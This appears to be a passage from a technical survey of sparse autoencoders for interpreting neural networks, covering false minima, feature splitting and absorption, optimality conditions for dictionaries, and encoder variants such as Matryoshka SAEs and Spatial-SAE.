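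Both features activate the first atom, and both are reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5 each. Moving the atom towards one feature would worsen the other's reconstruction more than it improved the first's, so the gradient is zero. The second atom could represent one of the features perfectly, but it is inactive and so gets no gradient. Training is stuck with one atom that mixes two features and one dead atom.

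Training can escape a minimum with a dead atom if the atom is repointed towards a badly reconstructed data point, as K-SVD and Bricken and colleagues do. Tang and colleagues cite such minima to explain why this works. They also propose *feature anchoring*, which fixes some atoms to directions researchers already know, and report that it improves recovery. Anchoring depends on already having reliable directions.

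False minima are one reason two runs can disagree even if the data determine the dictionary. Agreement between runs doesn't rule out false minima, since both runs could settle in the same one.

### Agreement and use by the network

Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, apart from their signs, as long as no two components explain equal variance. Yet the principal components of image patches didn't resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. Even perfect agreement between runs shows only that the data and the method determine the result, not that the result corresponds to parts of the system that produced the data.

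The same applies to an SAE. Suppose two concepts always occur together in the training text, but the network would treat them differently if they occurred apart. Every run might learn one atom for both. Every run could also learn a pattern that is in the activations but that no later layer uses.

Barez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting stability across seeds and, separately, testing atoms by intervening on the network. Removing an atom's contribution should remove the corresponding concept from the model's responses, activating the atom alone should produce the corresponding behaviour, and the effect should be limited to that concept. They also advise describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, since others may reconstruct the activations equally well.

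## Feature splitting and absorption as effects of the objective

Two SAEs of the same size can learn different atoms because training started from different random weights, but the differences between SAEs of different sizes are more systematic. A concept with one atom in a small SAE often has several in a larger one, each covering part of the concept. This is called *feature splitting*. Some SAEs also show *feature absorption*, where a general atom stays inactive on inputs that clearly contain its concept because a more specific atom is active instead. Both patterns could come from how the network organises its concepts or from the method used to find them.

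### One base64 atom becomes many

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described splitting in their one-layer transformer. One of their examples was base64, which encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 512 atoms had one atom for base64 text, an SAE with 4,096 had three, and an SAE with 16,384 had many more.

Of the three atoms, one was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the third until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text. Together the three seemed to cover the same tokens as the single atom in the smallest dictionary.

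The narrower atoms also had different effects on the model's predictions. The digit atom raised the probability of a digit as the next token much less than the letter atom did, probably because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. These distinctions are therefore present in the activations, not artifacts of the SAE. But their presence does not explain why the larger dictionary has no general base64 atom alongside the specific ones.

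### An atom for "S" that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a word, a concept that is easy to check. They asked Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of many words, trained a linear probe for each letter, and compared the probes with atoms from the Gemma Scope SAEs.

One atom in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier. However, it was inactive on the word "short", which the model could spell and the probe classified correctly. An atom for variants of "short" was active instead. Its cosine with the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general atom's. But its coefficient was about five times as large as the general atom's usually was, so it supplied about as much of the "S" direction as the general atom usually did.

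Removing the atom for "short" by setting its coefficient to zero affected the model's answer far more than removing any other atom. After Chanin and colleagues deleted the "S" direction from this atom, removing the atom no longer had a significant effect. The network therefore represented and used the first letter of "short", but the SAE had moved this information into the atom for the word.

They counted a case as absorption if the letter's main atoms were all inactive, the probe was right, and one other atom, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. This probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases in which the general atom is only weakened or several atoms together replace it. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs for other models, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.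 An atom that seems to detect deception could also stay inactive in some cases of deception, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal this.

Chanin and colleagues also reproduced absorption without a language model, showing that a hierarchy in the data is enough to cause it. They generated data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four atoms. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more common one, the common feature's atom was inactive whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's atom pointed along the sum of the two.

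### A parent and a child

A small example shows why. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction of a general concept (the parent) and c is the direction of a specific one (the child). Half the data points are p and the other half are p + c, so the child never occurs without the parent. For now, the SAE adds no constant vector.

| Dictionary | Code of p | Code of p + c | Average L1 | Average L0 |
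|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.21 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, so the second has the lower loss, although its first atom is inactive on half the inputs that contain p. The second dictionary also has the lower L0, so replacing the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty or a TopK rule does not remove the incentive.

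The saving arises because the vector p + c has length 1.41, while going along p and then along c covers a total length of 2. The direct route is shorter unless p and c point in the same direction.

A one-pass encoder can compute the second set of codes exactly. The encoder row p − c gives 1 for the input p and 0 for p + c, and the row √2c gives 0 for p and 1.41 for p + c. The objective alone can therefore cause absorption, without any encoder error. The first atom is p, but its encoder row is p − c. Chanin and colleagues suggest that such mismatches between an atom and its encoder row could help detect absorption, although they can have other causes.

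SAEs usually add a constant vector b. Every data point in this example contains p, so b could equal p, and the dictionary would then need only c. This doesn't work if many data points contain neither concept. Suppose half the data points are zero, a quarter are p and a quarter are p + c. When λ is small, the best b is zero, and the average L1 is 0.75 for the first dictionary and 0.60 for the second.

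### Conditions for an optimal dictionary

Dorrell derived conditions that explain feature splitting and absorption without assuming how the data were generated. The analysis uses the L1 objective with non-negative codes, ignores the encoder, and examines the dictionaries that no small change could improve.

Let mₖ be the average coefficient of atom k over all the data. For each atom j, consider only the data points in which j is inactive. If the dictionary is optimal, there are weights yᵢ on these points, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, such that

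Σᵢ yᵢ zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾/mₖ = 1 − dⱼ·dₖ for every other atom k

Some weighted average of the inputs that don't contain atom j must give every other atom a particular coefficient. This coefficient is the atom's usual average if the atom is perpendicular to j, and close to zero if it nearly coincides with j.

If atom k is active only when atom j is active, the left side is zero, so dⱼ·dₖ must be 1 and the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore has no atom that is active only when a different atom is active. The dictionary of p and c has such an atom, so it is not optimal.

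The dictionary of p and (p + c)/√2 satisfies the condition. Its atoms overlap by 0.71, so the right side is 0.29. In the dataset where half the points are zero, the second atom is active on a quarter of the points. On those points its coefficient is four times its average, and the first atom is inactive. Giving them a total weight of 0.07 and the zero points the remaining weight produces 0.29. The same weights work when the atoms are swapped.

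Splitting and absorption are two ways of meeting the condition. In splitting, a dictionary has separate atoms for labradors, poodles and every other breed, and none for dogs in general. In absorption, it keeps a "dog" atom that is active only for dogs whose breed has no atom of its own. Both arrangements replace a hierarchy with mutually exclusive categories. Dorrell shows that such categories meet the condition if each is present less than half the time, whatever the directions of their atoms.

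A dictionary that leaves out a concept can distort the atoms for related ones. If it has an atom for dogs but none for labradors, the "dog" atom must tilt towards the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network. In the example with p and c, if b stays at zero and λ is small, the best single atom points about 32 degrees away from p. The broad atom in a small SAE may therefore also be a distorted version of the parent.

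### Testing trained dictionaries

Dorrell tested the condition on a ReLU SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 activations of GPT-2 Small for text from OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. Roughly 3,700 atoms were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of the 14 million ordered pairs of these atoms violated the condition.

English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. Dorrell also applied the SAE to other layers of the same network and found 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and three at layer 10.

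One atom, for example, responded to foreign words such as "résumé" in English text. On French Wikipedia it was active almost everywhere, so an atom for words such as "as" and "like" was active only alongside it. Another atom responded to islands and beaches in web pages, but in Python code it was active only within indentation, so its label from English text would be badly misleading there.

A single token on which the child is active without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass the test, so finding no violations on the training data is only weak evidence that the SAE is close to an optimum. The violations on other data are more informative, because they show that the dictionary does not suit that data.

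### No privileged size

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning with unlimited atoms would return an idealised set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, splitting would gradually reveal the network's own features, and choosing the right number of atoms would matter less.

Dorrell's analysis gives a different limit for the L1 objective. Whenever two different atoms are active on a data point, a single atom pointing at that point can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller L1 norm. With unlimited atoms, the best dictionary therefore needs only one active atom per data point. It needs an atom for each direction from b in which there are data more than λ/2 away. In one dimension there are only two directions, which explains the opposed pairs of atoms in some SAEs. In two dimensions, a dictionary of 30 atoms trained on cross-shaped data used only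 four, one for each arm.

A language model's activations depend on context, so they probably point in almost as many different directions as there are tokens in the data. A large enough dictionary would then represent individual examples instead of concepts.

This happens even without a hierarchy. If p and c occur independently, each in half the data, the dictionary {p, c} has an average L1 of 1. Adding (p + c)/√2 as a third atom reduces it to 0.85. Real SAEs have far fewer atoms than training tokens, so they are far from the limit, but the L1 penalty favors adding atoms for combinations at every dictionary size.

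Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAE atoms form a complete list of elementary features. One method, *stitching*, inserts atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these atoms improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it had been missing information. Others could replace atoms in the smaller SAE that behaved similarly.

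The other method trains a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the atoms of the first. The meta-SAE often broke an atom from a large SAE into a combination of atoms from a smaller one. Chanin and colleagues cite an example in which an atom for Einstein decomposed into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and the atoms of the larger ones were not elementary. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

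A meta-SAE might also split (p + c)/√2 back into p and c. But it is a sparse coding method too, so the parts it finds need not be elementary either.

### The geometry each encoder assumes

The objective is only one source of structure. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analysed the region of activation space where each atom is active. An atom can represent one concept only if this region matches the region that the concept occupies.

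In an SAE with a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder, each atom is active for all inputs on one side of a flat boundary, so using these SAEs assumes that such a boundary can separate each concept from the others. Suppose one concept corresponds to 1 unit of some direction and another to 3 units of the same direction. An atom that is active for the first concept but not at the origin is also active for the second.

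A TopK encoder makes atoms compete, which gives more flexible regions, and it can separate concepts that lie at different angles. But fixing the number of active atoms is only appropriate if all concepts have the same dimensionality, and earlier research suggests that dimensionality varies. For example, a model may represent whether a statement is true along a single direction but arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders can adapt to this difference by using more atoms for some inputs than for others.

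Hindupur and colleagues conclude that SAEs with different encoders are not interchangeable, even when their reconstruction and sparsity are similar. They designed an encoder called SpaDE for concepts with curved boundaries and different dimensionalities, and report that it finds concepts the other SAEs miss.

### Nested dictionaries

One response to splitting and absorption is to change the objective so that general atoms have to reconstruct the activation without the specific ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues did this in 2025 with the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls. It computes one code and uses it to reconstruct the activation from the first few atoms alone, from larger and larger groups that contain them, and from the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions.

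For example, suppose that 20% of data points equal the parent atom p, 5% equal p + c, where c is the child atom, and the rest are zero.

| First atom | Second atom | Average L1 | Squared error with the first atom alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | c | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| p | (p + c)/√2 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| (p + c)/√2 | p | 0.27 | 0.20 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly when both atoms are available, so an ordinary SAE would have the lowest loss with one of the last two. The extra error term reverses this order if λ is small. When absorption leaves the first atom inactive on p + c, the first group reconstructs nothing there, which raises the loss.

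But the first group creates a different distortion, because a single atom chosen only to minimise its own error would point about 13 degrees from p, towards c. The general atom can therefore still pick up part of the child, as in an ordinary SAE that is too small. The reversal also depends on the child being rare. If the child occurred in most of the data points that contain the parent, (p + c)/√2 would be the better first atom.

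Bussmann and colleagues reported that nested SAEs had less absorption than ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, but slightly worse reconstruction. The nested version of DB-KSVD showed a similar trade-off. Researchers also have to choose the group sizes in a nested dictionary, which builds in an assumption about how many general concepts there are.

### Neighbouring patches

Another response is to change the prior. An L1 penalty is equivalent to a prior on the codes. An SAE's loss is a sum over data points, so this prior also treats the codes of different data points as independent. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* examines the consequences for vision models, which compute a separate activation for each patch of an image.

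Shuffling the patches of an image leaves an ordinary SAE's loss unchanged, so nothing in the loss favours using the same atom across a whole object. In practice, an atom for a staircase may be inactive on some of the staircase's patches, where other atoms are active instead. Yet the activations of neighbouring patches are related. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image.

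The proposed Spatial-SAE writes the code of patch i as sᵢ + rᵢ, where sᵢ is a smooth part that the encoder estimates from the neighbours and rᵢ covers local detail. Besides the usual sparsity penalties, its loss includes

(μ/2) Σ wᵢⱼ ( ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖² ), summing over pairs of neighbouring patches

μ sets the strength of the term, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of each pair. The term raises the loss when the smooth parts of neighbours differ and lowers it when their local parts differ. A further penalty on the size of the local parts prevents them from growing without limit.

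On artificial images with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than the matching ordinary SAE in all 300 comparisons for both TopK and BatchTopK, in 98.7% for JumpReLU and in 85.7% for ReLU. Its reconstruction was always better with JumpReLU and always worse with the other three. The images had spatial structure similar to what the method assumes, although they did not follow its prior exactly. Removing the spatial term from the two-part model lowered F1 scores by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the more elaborate encoder does not account for all of the improvement.

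One measure for DINOv2 activations is the F1 score of the best atom for each labelled object class, divided by that of a linear probe. With TopK, the average ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, but reconstruction became worse, especially for fine detail.

This is evidence that the independence assumption contributes to fragmentation. It is weaker evidence that the new atoms are closer to the network's own features. The human labels cover connected regions, so a penalty that favours smooth maps should improve the match with those labels however the network represents the objects.
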